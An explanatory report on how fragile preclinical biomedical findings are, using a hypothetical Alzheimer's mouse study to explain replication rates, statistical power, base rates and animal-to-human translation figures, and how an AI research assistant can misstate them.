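# How AI research assistants should convey how fragile preclinical biomedical findings are

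## What preclinical findings are and what an AI assistant does with them

A preclinical finding is a result that researchers get from cells, tissue or laboratory animals before anyone tests the treatment in people. Drug developers use these findings to choose which compounds to test in people, and scientists use them to learn how diseases work. The findings are fragile evidence about people. Many effects are smaller or disappear when another laboratory repeats the experiment, and few treatments that work in animals become medicines. AI systems now read these studies and restate them for patients, journalists and scientists who may never read the paper.

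Suppose researchers publish a paper on a compound that improved memory in a study of 20 mice, ten of which received it. The mice carry human gene mutations that cause plaques to form in their brains. These plaques are clumps of the protein amyloid-beta, which also build up in people with Alzheimer's disease. A user whose parent has Alzheimer's finds the paper and asks an AI assistant whether the compound will help.

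In June 2026, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center (*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). They found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, and 22% use them to learn about treatments. Among the health users, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful and 48% called it somewhat helpful. These ratings don't measure accuracy, and a user can't easily notice when an answer overstates what a mouse study showed.

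### From cell culture to approval

Testing of a compound usually starts with cells in a dish. These experiments can show that the compound reaches its molecular target and changes what the cell does, but conditions in the dish may be far from those in a body. For example, *Lost in translation*, a critical review of Alzheimer's mouse research, reports that experiments meant to show that amyloid-beta poisons neurons used concentrations about a thousand times those in a living brain. An animal study adds digestion, blood, organs and behavior, so it can show whether the compound does anything useful in a whole animal.

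Regulators mostly want animal data on a drug's toxicity and dosing, rather than on whether it works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs companies may sell in the United States, and *Step 2*, its public guide to preclinical research, is mainly about toxicity and dosing. A developer submits the animal data with a plan for the human trial. According to *Step 3*, the FDA's guide to clinical research, the agency then has 30 days to let the trial start or put it on hold. The usual grounds for a hold are risks to volunteers, unqualified investigators and missing information. Permission to begin a trial is therefore weak evidence that a drug works.

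The human trials run in phases. The numbers of people and the durations below are FDA's.

| Stage | Who or what researchers test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | Cells or tissue | Action on a molecular target | Whether the compound works in a whole body |
| Animal study | Often a few dozen animals | Effects on behavior and organs, toxicity, a starting dose | Whether people respond the same way |
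| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, several months | Tolerable dose, short-term side effects | Whether the drug helps |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients, several months to 2 years | Side effects in patients, early signs of benefit | Whether the benefit is real |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients, 1 to 4 years | Benefit in a defined group, most of the safety data | Very rare or late harms |
| Phase 4 | Several thousand patients, after approval | Harms in wider use | |

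The FDA estimates that roughly 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33% from Phase 2 and 25–30% from Phase 3. The steep losses begin in Phase 2, when trials start to test whether a drug helps people and not only whether they tolerate it.

For approval, the developer must supply what US law calls substantial evidence of effectiveness. For decades that generally meant two large controlled trials, but *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported in February that FDA's leaders had made one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence the default. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a nonbinding draft from June, describes what could count as confirmatory evidence. Laboratory evidence about a drug's mechanism may qualify in some cases, for example when a single faulty gene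 causes the disease and the drug corrects the fault. Common Alzheimer's disease has no such simple cause. Animal experiments can replace human trials of effectiveness only under a separate rule, which covers treatments for exposure to toxic biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear substances when trials in people would be unethical or unfeasible. The compound in the mouse paper therefore can't be approved without trials in patients.

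### Four questions inside the word "fragile"

Someone who calls the mouse finding fragile could mean that the experiment was poor, that another laboratory would not get the same result, that people would not respond as the mice did, or that the effect would be too small or too dangerous to be useful. Different evidence bears on each of these doubts.

Whether the experiment was sound depends on how that one laboratory ran it, including whether the researchers assigned mice to the two groups at random and whether the person scoring the memory test knew which mice had received the compound. Readers of this literature often could not tell. Egan, Vesterinen and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence synthesis in trial design*, reviewed 427 publications on treatments in Alzheimer's mice and found that fewer than one in five reported random assignment or blinded scoring. None reported calculating beforehand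 how many animals the experiment needed. Some of those teams may have blinded their scoring without reporting it, but readers cannot assume that they did.

An experiment can also fail because of its memory test. In *Preclinical trials in Alzheimer's disease*, Faisal, Aid and colleagues (2023) ran standard tests on female 5xFAD mice, a widely used plaque-forming strain. At five months the mice learned to swim to a visibly marked platform as well as normal mice did, and several other memory tests showed little or no deficit for a drug to repair. By 13 to 14 months the mice failed even the marked-platform test, probably because they no longer recognized the platform as a way out of the water, so scores at that age are a poor measure of memory. The younger mice struggled most when they had to learn a new platform position after mastering an old one. Faisal and colleagues estimated that a study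 would need up to 22 plaque-forming mice per group to detect a complete return to normal on that task, compared with the ten in the invented experiment.

A result replicates if it recurs when someone repeats the experiment with new data. A sound experiment can fail to replicate because its result was a fluke or depended on how one laboratory houses and handles its mice. Replication also does not prove that an experiment was sound, since a flawed one can give the same result reliably if every laboratory copies the flaw. FDA notes that two identical human trials may share a hidden bias, so agreement between two trials of different design can be more persuasive.

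A result translates when an effect seen in animals also occurs in humans, and the choice of mouse matters a great deal to whether it does. According to Sasner, Rangel-Barajas and Oblak (2026), in *Progress towards improving mouse models for preclinical testing of treatments*, most Alzheimer's mice carry mutations that cause an inherited form accounting for fewer than 5% of cases. The user's parent almost certainly has the common late-onset form. Most plaque-forming strains also develop neither the tangles of tau protein nor the brain shrinkage seen in patients, according to *Lost in translation*, and some form plaques at two to four months of age, which the review equates to a child of four to eight.

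Sasner and colleagues distinguish three ways a mouse can resemble the disease. It can share the causes (construct validity), share the visible features (face validity), or respond to a treatment in a way that predicts how patients will respond (predictive validity). The user is asking about predictive validity. Newer strains carry common human risk genes and match the causes more closely, but nobody has yet tested prospectively whether they predict drug results any better.

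Even if a preclinical finding holds up in people, the effect may not be worth having. Lecanemab and donanemab, two antibodies that clear amyloid, slowed decline in patients with early Alzheimer's. Sasner and colleagues describe the benefit as statistically significant but modest, and both drugs can cause brain swelling and small bleeds. The FDA requires that a drug's effect matter to patients and, as a separate judgment, that its benefits outweigh its risks.

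To become a treatment, a compound must pass replication, translation and clinical worth in turn, so the chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the mouse result has a one-in-two chance of recurring, that a result which recurs has a one-in-five chance of appearing in people, and that an effect in people has a one-in-three chance of being large and safe enough to use. The compound then has a one-in-thirty chance of becoming a treatment. If a second laboratory repeats the mouse result, that chance rises to one in fifteen, which is real progress for the researchers but makes very little difference to the user's parent.

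### The shared terms, with the mice as the example

Suppose the untreated mice took 40 seconds on average to find a hidden platform and the treated mice took 30. Suppose also that the standard deviation within each group, which measures how widely individual times spread around the average, was 10 seconds. The **effect size** is how large the difference is, measured here in standard deviations. It is (40 − 30) / 10 = 1.0, which would be a big effect.

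**Statistical significance** concerns how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the compound did nothing. Here, with ten mice per group, that is about 4% of the time, which is under the conventional 5% cutoff. This does not mean the compound has a 96% chance of working. The data also fit a wide range of true effects, from less than one second saved to about 19 (the 95% confidence interval). Because the groups are so small, a difference must be at least roughly 0.94 standard deviations to pass the cutoff. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, every experiment of this size that found a significant benefit would report one nearly twice as large as the true benefit, or larger. FDA warns that large trials, by contrast, can detect effects too small to matter to patients.

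A **base rate** is how often findings of a given kind turn out to hold, before anyone looks at the details of one study. It determines how much a significant result is worth. The same FDA draft notes that the risk of wrongly concluding that a drug works depends on three things: how likely it was to work beforehand, the false-positive rate, and the study's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. As a formula:

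share of positive results that are real = (power × base rate) / (power × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If 10 of every 100 candidate compounds truly improve memory in these mice, tests with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would produce 8 real positives and 4.5 false ones, so 64% of the positives would be real. If power falls to 30%, as it easily can with small groups, there would be 3 real positives and still 4.5 false ones, and the share would drop to 40%. The individual papers could look identical in both scenarios, and even the real effects would be established only in mice.

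**Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and how often the stated thing proves true. If an assistant gives many compounds a 5% chance of becoming treatments, and about 5% of them do, it is well calibrated on that kind of question. One answer about one compound isn't enough to judge this. Cautious wording doesn't make an assistant calibrated either. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its GPT-5 models were more likely to use hedging language on health questions, but hedging helps a reader only if it varies with the evidence. If an assistant attaches "may" to both the mouse compound and an approved drug, the user can't tell from the wording that the evidence for them differs.

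A **generic statement** is an unquantified present-tense claim about a whole category, such as "the compound improves memory." It omits the species, the number of animals and the fact that the effect was observed once, and most readers will assume it applies to people. A **caveat** is a statement that limits what a finding shows, such as "in mice" or "no other laboratory has repeated this."

### Summarizing, synthesizing and extrapolating

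An assistant could do three different jobs with the mouse paper, and it can go wrong differently in each.

A summary restates what one paper contains, and anyone can check it against the paper. The typical error is a mismatch, such as changing "20 mice" to "patients" or presenting a past-tense result as a general truth. But a summary that matches the paper can still mislead if the researchers overclaimed.

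Synthesis means combining many studies into one judgment, and an assistant can describe each paper correctly and still get that judgment wrong. It might miss the failures, count two papers on the same animals as separate evidence, or give a weak experiment the same weight as a strong one. Unpublished failures are a particular hazard because no search will find them. Partly for this reason, a US National Institute on Aging database accepts negative results from Alzheimer's animal studies (Chakroborty, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025, *AlzPED*). Often there is also little to combine. *From a mouse* (Egan, Vesterinen and colleagues, 2016), the full version of the Edinburgh review, covers 357 treatments, and in the 2013 abstract only 16 of them had outcomes in five or more publications. For a typical compound, a synthesis has to rely on how similar compounds fared.

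Extrapolating means drawing conclusions that go beyond anything the papers tested. The user's question requires it, though it looks like a request for a summary, because nothing in the mouse paper could confirm or refute an answer about a 78-year-old with late-onset disease. An assistant can draw on the base rate for similar compounds, the known differences between these mice and patients, and any available human data. The typical mistake is to present an extrapolation as a summary, citing the paper for a guess about the parent and making the guess seem better supported than it is.

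Overclaiming is the more obvious failure in all three jobs, but an assistant can also dismiss evidence that deserves weight. Dismissing the amyloid antibody research as "only mice" would have been a mistake. Sasner and colleagues credit plaque-forming mice with helping researchers design lecanemab and donanemab and choose doses. Some mice given anti-amyloid antibodies also developed damage to blood vessels in the brain, an early sign of the swelling and bleeding that later became a central safety problem in patients. *Lost in translation* is much more critical of these drugs and the theory behind them, but still supports using mice to study inflammation and how brain cells interact. Dismissing the memory result may do little harm to the user with an ill parent, since no doctor can prescribe the compound anyway, but a scientist planning the first human trial of a similar antibody would miss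 a warning about bleeding in the brain if the assistant dismissed the mouse data.

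## What happens when laboratories repeat preclinical experiments

The one-in-two chance that the mouse memory result would recur was invented. Researchers have estimated actual replication rates by repeating selected published experiments. Most of their estimates are below one half, and even when a repeat finds an effect in the same direction as the original, the effect is usually much smaller.

### Early figures from Bayer and Amgen

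The best-known early figures came from two drug companies that had tried to reproduce promising findings in cancer biology and related fields. Bayer reported in 2011 that 25% of its attempts succeeded, and Amgen reported 11% in 2012. As Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, the companies treated most of the details as proprietary and released very little about which studies had failed, how their scientists had repeated them or what had gone wrong. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the original findings were weak or the repeats were done poorly. The two reports did a lot to start the debate, but now that documented projects exist, an assistant shouldn't quote their figures as the replication rate of preclinical research.

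Nonprofit and academic groups also struggled to reproduce earlier results. The ALS Therapy Development Institute tested more than 100 potential drugs in a mouse model of the nerve disease ALS and saw no benefit from any of them, although earlier researchers had reported benefits in that model. In a program that repeated 12 spinal cord injury studies, only two findings clearly held up, one under narrow conditions and the other with a much weaker effect.

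### Fifty repeated cancer experiments

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology worked in public from 2013 to 2020. Its organizers chose 193 experiments from 53 high-impact cancer papers published between 2010 and 2012. They wrote protocols for as many of these experiments as they could, and outside experts reviewed each protocol before laboratory work began. The journal eLife asked reviewers of the finished studies to disregard whether the repeats had succeeded.

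Independent laboratories completed replications of 50 experiments from 23 papers. Fifteen of the experiments used live animals, and the rest used cells or other material outside a living body. One experiment could test several effects, such as a treatment's effects on tumor size and on survival, so there were 158 effects in total. The original researchers had concluded that something made a difference in 136 cases (positive effects) and that it did not in 22 (null effects).

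Across the 97 positive effects for which the original papers gave numbers, the median fell from 2.96 standard deviations in the original experiments to 0.43 in the repeats, a drop of 85%. Of the 97 effects, 94 were smaller in the repeats, compared with about half expected if the original estimates had been accurate.

Errington, Mathur and colleagues then applied five yes-or-no tests to each effect and counted a repeat as successful if it passed at least three. By that standard, 39 of the 97 positive effects replicated (40%), compared with 12 of the 15 null effects (80%). Including the null effects raises the overall rate to 46%. The 40% figure is more relevant when a user asks about a treatment that reportedly worked, because that is a positive effect.

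Animal experiments did far worse than the others on one of the tests, with only 12% of their positive effects statistically significant in the same direction when repeated, compared with 54%. The effects shrank by similar proportions, 84% in animals and 78% elsewhere, but the animal effects were smaller to begin with, with a median of 1.61 standard deviations against 3.65, so fewer remained detectable. The team concluded that the size of the original effect predicts replication better than whether the experiment used animals.

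### Why most of the planned cancer experiments never finished

The project's organizers had to abandon almost three quarters of the experiments they selected. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes the stages at which these experiments were dropped.

None of the 193 experiments was published in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it without asking questions. Data were publicly available for only four, and for 68% the team could not get any data even after writing to the original researchers. Those researchers were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help or never replied. Some questioned the value of replication and declined to assist. Getting materials could also cause delays. One laboratory agreed to share a piece of engineered DNA, but the legal agreement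 was still unfinished more than a year later, and the team rebuilt the DNA itself.

Reviewers approved protocols for 87 experiments, and laboratories started 76 of them. Of those 76, 51 needed changes after work began, and the team could fully make the changes in only 21. The protocol for one brain cancer study required at least 80% of the cells to show activity of an added gene before implantation in mice. The laboratory never reached that level, despite new cells and advice from the original researchers, and the team stopped as costs kept rising. The team also dropped some workable early-stage experiments to pay for others that were closer to completion.

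An unfinished experiment leaves the original claim untested. The statement "only 50 of 193 experiments could be repeated" describes how hard the published work was to repeat, but it is easy to misreport as a replication rate of 26%. The success rates above apply only to the experiments that laboratories finished.

### Randomly chosen experiments from Brazil

High-impact cancer papers may not be typical of biomedical research. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026), in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, instead drew experiments at random from articles that mostly Brazilian teams had published between 1998 and 2017. It covered three common methods:

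- The elevated plus maze uses live rodents. Researchers place the animal on a raised cross with open and enclosed arms, and treat time spent in the open arms as a sign of low anxiety.
- The MTT assay uses cultured cells. A chemical changes color in living cells, which lets researchers estimate how many have survived a treatment.
- RT-PCR measures how active a gene is, in samples that can come from animals or from cell lines.

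The organizers took 20 experiments for each method and assigned each experiment to three laboratories. From each article, they chose the first statistically significant comparison. The laboratories received the methods without the article or its results and filled in the missing details themselves. In total, 56 laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications. A committee that had not seen the results rejected 53 of these for reasons such as departures from the protocol, samples that were too small, or cell samples that were not independent of one another. That left 90 valid replications of 45 experiments.

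Between 20% and 44% of the experiments replicated, depending on the test. *Reproducibility*, eLife's interview with the team, records that an earlier preprint gave a range of 15% to 45%. The organizers later found mistakes in how they had compiled the data and corrected 26 of the 143 replications. One of eLife's reviewers called the error rate a little concerning. The organizers replied that they had been surprised too, and that some laboratories had probably approved their compiled results without checking them carefully.

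The table compares the two projects. The cancer figures count positive effects, and the Brazilian figures count experiments, combining all valid repeats of each one. A 95% prediction interval is the range in which a new result should fall 95% of the time, allowing for chance in both the original experiment and the new one.

| Test of success | Cancer project | Brazilian project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat points the same way as the original | 79% | not used |
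| Repeat is significant in the same direction | 43% | 20% |
| Repeat's estimate is inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 43% | 29% |
| Original estimate is inside the repeat's 95% confidence interval | 18% | not used |
| Repeat's estimate is inside the original's 95% prediction interval | 58% | not used |
| Original estimate is inside the repeats' 95% prediction interval | not used | 44% |
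| Original and repeat are significant when pooled | 62% | not used |
| At least half of the repeats are significant | not used | 22% |
| At least half of the repeating laboratories call it a success | not used | 42% |

Effects shrank in Brazil as well. The median difference between treated and untreated groups was 80% in the original articles and 8% in the repeats. Measurements varied much more in the repeats than in the originals, especially for RT-PCR, which left some experiments with too little power to detect the original difference. This probably explains some of the failures. Among the 35 experiments with adequate power, success rates on the three main statistical tests ranged from 26% to 38%.

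eLife's editors called the study important and its evidence convincing. One reviewer praised the random selection, which may make the results more representative than those of earlier projects. Another pointed out that repeating one experiment per article, out of context, does little to settle disputes within a field. A reviewer also asked for confidence intervals around the percentages, and the team answered that readers could easily calculate them. With the method that the reviewer suggested, the 20% figure (9 of 45 experiments) has an interval of roughly 11% to 34%, and the 44% figure (17 of 39) one of roughly 29% to 59%. An assistant that quotes either number to the nearest percent, without its range, makes it sound more exact than it is.

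The team also looked for features associated with better replication. Effects shrank less in MTT experiments and when the original measurements had varied little. Seventy researchers who predicted the outcomes beforehand were too optimistic overall but had some success in telling which results would hold up. The outcomes are openly shared, so they could also help test whether AI systems can do the same. Experiments from senior authors who published a great deal replicated somewhat worse, but the team considers this tentative because it tested many possible predictors and the link was weak. Journal and university rankings did not predict how well experiments replicated. The paper's abstract links experiments that researchers rated as challenging with less shrinkage, but its discussion contradicts this and links them with more.

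### Why effects shrink

Small samples are part of the explanation. The significance cutoff for the mouse experiment is 2.10 times the standard error of the difference between the groups, which is about √(2/10) standard deviations with ten mice in each:

smallest significant effect = 2.10 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.94 standard deviations

If the compound's true effect is 0.5, a significant result in the right direction therefore overstates it by at least 88%. Only about 18% of such experiments would reach significance in the right direction, and the average estimated effect in those that did would be about 1.24, roughly two and a half times the true effect. The researchers would need about 64 mice per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the true effect.

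Small samples make the literature as a whole too optimistic when they are combined with publication bias, the tendency of positive results to reach print more often than null ones. If researchers published every experiment, the overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel and the average would be close to 0.5. A reader who sees only the significant experiments sees an average of 1.24. The next laboratory's result isn't filtered this way, so the effect appears to shrink even though nothing about the mice has changed. Choosing only significant results to replicate can also cause shrinkage. The Brazilian team chose its experiments this way, and it notes that some shrinkage would have occurred even without publication bias.

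Missing randomization and blinding cause a different kind of error, which larger samples don't fix. Suppose the person timing the swims knows which mice received the compound, and unconsciously stops the clock a second early for them and a second late for the others. With a standard deviation of 10 seconds, this adds 0.2 standard deviations to the measured effect, however many mice there are. A researcher who puts the first mice caught into one group can create a similar bias if the easiest mice to catch are also the slowest.

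The original cancer papers rarely reported these safeguards. Of the 15 animal experiments, one reported random assignment, and none reported blinding or calculating the sample size in advance. But the replication projects don't show how much this mattered. The cancer team couldn't compare experiments with and without safeguards because almost none had them. In Brazil, effects shrank more in animal experiments that reported more safeguards, but the team thinks this was probably chance, given the small sample. The case for randomization and blinding rests on how bias arises, and these two projects don't change it much.

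### The share of positive findings that are true

The formula introduced with the base rate assumed that researchers run and report every experiment fairly. A fuller version adds a term for bias, meaning the share of experiments that should have come out negative but end up as positive findings through unblinded scoring or selective analysis:

share of positive findings that are true = T / (T + F)

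T = base rate × [power + bias × (1 − power)]

F = (1 − base rate) × [false-positive rate + bias × (1 − false-positive rate)]

Suppose laboratories test 1,000 compounds, of which 100 improve memory in mice. Each test has 18% power, as in the ten-mouse experiment, and a 5% false-positive rate, and bias causes 10% of results that would have been negative to be reported as positive. The 100 working compounds produce 26 positive findings, 18 without bias and 8 because of it. The 900 useless compounds produce 131, 45 by chance and about 86 through bias. Only 26 of the 157 positive findings, or 17%, are true. Without bias, the share would be 29%.

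Suppose a second laboratory repeats all 157 experiments without bias and with enough mice for 80% power. About 76% of the findings that replicate would be true, compared with about 4% of those that don't. One good independent repeat therefore changes the odds that a finding is true more than almost any detail in the original paper could, so an assistant should look for one before describing a mouse result as established, even in mice.

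All of these inputs are assumptions. In 2005 John Ioannidis used a theoretical analysis of this sort to estimate that more than half of research findings are false, but critics can reach a different figure by choosing other inputs. The replication projects instead measure how often findings replicate, though that rate is not the same as the share of findings that are true.

### Running one experiment in several laboratories

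Some researchers now run the same animal experiment in several laboratories as part of one study, with random assignment and blinding throughout. The German government has funded 17 such projects to retest promising findings. *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* (Rotter, Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes replication, which keeps the original methods, from confirmatory studies, which deliberately change some of them to see whether the claim holds more widely, for instance by using older animals of both sexes. It cites a systematic assessment which found that studies in several laboratories often produce smaller effects than single-laboratory studies, and often null or mixed results.

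*Results of the preclinical multicenter randomized controlled paclitaxel-induced neuropathy prevention replication study* (2025) describes a mouse trial, run at three sites, of three drugs meant to prevent the nerve damage that the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel causes. One drug, nilotinib, was unexpectedly toxic when combined with paclitaxel. The other two showed a trend toward protection that was not statistically significant. The main measurement, of nerve signals, had about twice the standard deviation the researchers had seen at a single site. If the standard deviation doubles and the drug's benefit stays the same, the effect size halves, and a trial planned for 80% power has less than 30%. The researchers had first proposed a design that allowed for much more variation, but animal welfare experts rejected it as too speculative. The result is weak evidence that the two drugs fail, and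 it suggests that the single-site data had made the effect look easier to detect than it was.

Other effects do replicate. In 2025, *IMproving Preclinical Assessment of Cardioprotective Therapies (IMPACT)* reported on experiments at several sites on heart attacks in mice and rats. A central group assigned the treatments at random, and a core laboratory measured the heart damage without knowing which treatment each animal had received. Ischemic preconditioning, a brief interruption of the heart's blood supply before a longer blockage, still protected the heart, although the benefit varied. An assistant that treated every animal finding as equally doubtful would miss the difference between effects that replicate and effects that don't.

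The largest of these efforts concerns stroke. *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (2026) describes a network of six laboratories that enrolled 2,615 rodents and dropped the weaker treatments in stages. Lyden, whose team designed the network, says in Fierce Biotech's *To help drugs withstand the 'white hot heat' of human trials* that a common weakness in ordinary studies is that a researcher may pick a mouse from a box without knowing which one it is, but still know whether the injection contains the drug or a placebo. The network packaged its treatments centrally to hide their contents from researchers.

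Using the same methods doesn't remove all differences between laboratories. In *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (2025), ten laboratories recorded from the same brain regions with the same equipment while mice performed the same task. Some results still varied widely, partly because the probes ended up in slightly different places. Quality checks on the recordings improved agreement between laboratories.

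### What a failed repeat can prove

Researchers whose findings don't replicate can reasonably suspect that the people repeating the experiment made errors. Laboratory work depends on skills that papers rarely describe, and the Brazilian project documented some mistakes. In one protocol, someone copied a dose in the wrong unit, making it a thousand times too small. Two laboratories noticed and corrected the error, but a third did not, so the committee excluded the third laboratory's replication. The organizers acknowledge that they gave laboratories roughly one attempt, whereas scientists normally adjust a method until it works. They expect this limit to underestimate replicability, but they expect that allowing repeated adjustment would overestimate it, because people tend to stop adjusting when they get the result they expected.

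Several findings suggest that poorly done repeats are not the main reason replications fail. The Brazilian replications that the committee rejected succeeded about as often as those it accepted. Results also differed more between the original and its repeats than among the repeats, by a median factor of 1.21, although the repeating laboratories worked separately and didn't know what result to expect. This gap was clearest in the maze experiments with live rodents and negligible in the MTT experiments with cells. In the cancer project, success was not consistently linked to whether the original researchers had shared materials or how well they had explained their methods. These findings can't settle why any single replication failed, but a result that only the original laboratory can produce is fragile for everyone else, whichever laboratory is right about the biology.

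A second dispute concerns which experiments the projects included. The cancer team chose high-impact papers and finished about a quarter of the experiments. Surprising claims may attract more attention and are less likely to be true, but prominent journals may also check their papers more carefully. The team can't say which way the selection biased its results. The Brazilian project started with a random sample, but its organizers excluded experiments estimated to cost more than about $1,300 per replication. The participating laboratories also lacked the skills or equipment for 67 of 89 RT-PCR experiments. The first significant comparison in an article may be a preliminary test or involve a low dose, so failing to replicate it doesn't necessarily undermine the article's main conclusion.

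Neither project measured how often memory results in Alzheimer's mice replicate, so applying either rate directly to the compound in the mouse paper would be a guess. Still, both projects found that fewer than half of positive results replicated on most of the stricter tests, even though they chose their experiments in very different ways. Without more directly relevant evidence, less than half is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that a single positive finding would replicate on such a test.

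The tests of whether a repeat succeeded are also open to dispute, since the cancer project's success rate ranges from 18% to 79% depending on the test. Agreement in direction is a weak test because chance alone would produce it half the time. A prediction interval around the original result is wider when the original experiment was less precise, which makes it easier for a repeat to land inside. Pooling the two results does not correct for publication bias, which may have inflated the original estimate.

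A low replication rate alone doesn't show whether the original findings were false or the repeats were too small to detect real effects. In the invented field of 1,000 compounds, about 18% of the positive findings would be significant again, mainly because most of them were false. But about 18% would also be significant again if every finding were true, with an effect of 0.5, and laboratories repeated each one with ten mice per group.

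A repeat planned around the published effect can still be too small to reliably detect the true one. The cancer team chose sample sizes that gave at least an 80% chance of detecting the original effect. For a published effect of 1.24 standard deviations, that takes about 12 mice per group. If the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, a repeat of that size has only about a one in five chance of a significant result. A failure would be good evidence against the published effect size but much weaker evidence that the compound does nothing. Errington, Mathur and colleagues write that a failed repeat does not disconfirm a finding and calls for further investigation.

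The drop in effect size is the more informative result to report because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines a successful replication. "When laboratories repeated positive findings from prominent cancer papers, the typical effect was 85% smaller" gives a reader more information than "most cancer studies fail to replicate," and it doesn't imply that the original findings were all false.

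## How often treatments that work in animals reach patients

A mouse result can hold up in a second laboratory and still fail in people. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) measured how often treatments for many diseases get from animals to patients. It reported that 5% of treatments reached approval and that positive results in animals and people were 86% concordant. Journalists and campaigners quote both figures, often wrongly. Neither figure is the chance that a given mouse finding is true.

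### What Ineichen and colleagues counted

The team collected 122 systematic reviews (articles that search for and assess all the studies on a question) of how treatments moved from animals to humans. The reviews covered 54 diseases and 367 treatments, including surgery and diets as well as drugs. For each treatment, the team looked up the first animal study, the first human study of any kind, the first randomized trial (one that assigns patients to treatments by chance) and any approval. The team counted a treatment as approved if the FDA had approved it or if British or Swiss medical guidelines recommended it.

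Of all 367 treatments, 45% had reached a human study, 36% a randomized trial and 4% approval. Some were too new to have had enough time to advance, so the headline figures cover only the 281 treatments first tested in animals more than ten years earlier. Of these, 50% reached a human study, 40% a randomized trial and 5% approval.

Among treatments that reached each stage, the median time from the first animal study was 5 years to any human study, 7 years to a randomized trial and 10 years to approval. These medians exclude treatments that never reached the stage, so they don't predict how long a new one will take. About half of the approvals took more than 10 years, and the slowest took 34, so some of the 281 treatments may still be approved, and the eventual approval rate could be somewhat above 5%.

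The rates could also be too high, because researchers may be more likely to review translation from animals to patients in fields where at least some treatments have already succeeded. Ineichen and colleagues call this bias their most important limitation.

The rates differ a great deal between disease areas:

| Disease area | Treatments | Any human study | Randomized trial | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
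| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

Circulatory diseases account for more than half of the treatments but only one or two of the roughly 14 approvals. Among the other 115 treatments, the approval rate is about 10%. One review of cardiac arrest evaluated 190 drugs, so the overall 5% approval rate probably depends partly on how thoroughly reviewers in that field listed the drugs that had been tried. The rates for the smaller disease groups are very uncertain. Three of 15 cancer treatments were approved, which is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 45%, and zero of 16 in mental health is compatible with a rate as high as 19%.

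### Why 5% and 86% can both be right

The 5% figure counts treatments. The 86% figure compares two shares of studies, and it covers only 62 treatments, each with at least five published animal studies. For these treatments, 79% of 1,496 animal studies had positive results, compared with 62% of 515 human studies. The team calculated a ratio for each treatment and then pooled the ratios:

ratio = share of human studies with positive results / share of animal studies with positive results

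The pooled ratio was 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 0.92. Positive results were therefore about 14% less common in human studies than in animal studies. (Dividing the overall shares, 62 by 79, gives 0.78, because the pooled figure weights the treatments differently.)

Concordance normally means that animal and human results for the same treatment point in the same direction, which this ratio doesn't measure directly. Suppose 80% of drug A's animal studies and 40% of its human studies are positive, while for drug B the figures are 40% and 80%. Dividing the human figure by the animal figure gives ratios of 0.5 and 2. Analysts average such ratios on a logarithmic scale, and with equal weights the average is exactly 1, even though the animal results were a poor guide to both drugs.

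HealthDay's *Just 1 in 20 Animal Studies Yield Treatments That Make it to Humans* (2024) nevertheless reported that human trials replicate positive animal results 86% of the time. Magee (2024), in *New study finds that "just 5% of animal-tested drugs" make it to market*, interpreted the figure the same way on the website of Understanding Animal Research, a British group that defends such research. The study's abstract is easy to misread this way because it reports "86% concordance between positive results," so an assistant that reads only the abstract will probably repeat the mistake.

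A positive human study may still not lead to a useful treatment. Ineichen and colleagues counted a study as positive if it found a benefit on any outcome, including secondary ones, and they relied on the original researchers' conclusions. Many early human studies are small and have no comparison group. In randomized trials, the positive share fell to 50%.

Even when a treatment works in both animals and people, the effect may be much smaller in people. One of the 122 reviews covered a cancer treatment that uses a virus to attack tumors, which regressed in 80% to 100% of cases in animal experiments and 0% to 24% in human studies. Counting only whether results were positive can make the animal and human studies appear to agree, despite a difference that would matter to patients.

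Of every 100 treatments with more than ten years of follow-up, about 50 were tested in people, 40 reached a randomized trial and 5 won approval. That means about one in eight of those that reached a randomized trial were approved. A treatment can do well in an early trial and still not be approved because a larger trial fails, the benefit is too small, side effects appear or the money runs out.

Diseases rank differently on the two measures. Cancer had a ratio of 0.66 but the highest approval rate in the table, while circulatory disease had a ratio of 0.88 and an approval rate of 1%. The cancer ratio covers just three treatments, so the contrast is rough, but it would be unexpected if the ratio measured the chance of success.

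The 5% figure would be far too pessimistic as an estimate of the chance that a single mouse finding is true, because a compound may really improve memory in mice and never become a medicine. Repeated experiments are better evidence of whether the finding is true. The figure also includes treatments whose animal results were disappointing, and it counts a compound with one animal study the same as one with fifty. For 31% of the treatments that reached people, the first animal study came after the first human trial, so it could not have predicted that trial's result.

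### What approval rates leave out

Half of the treatments never reached a human study, and nobody knows how they would have performed. If developers picked the most promising candidates, the untested half would have done worse than the tested half. If they chose mainly by cost or patent rights, they may have passed over useful treatments. Developers also rarely test compounds in people after they fail in animals, so the data can't show how many of those would have worked.

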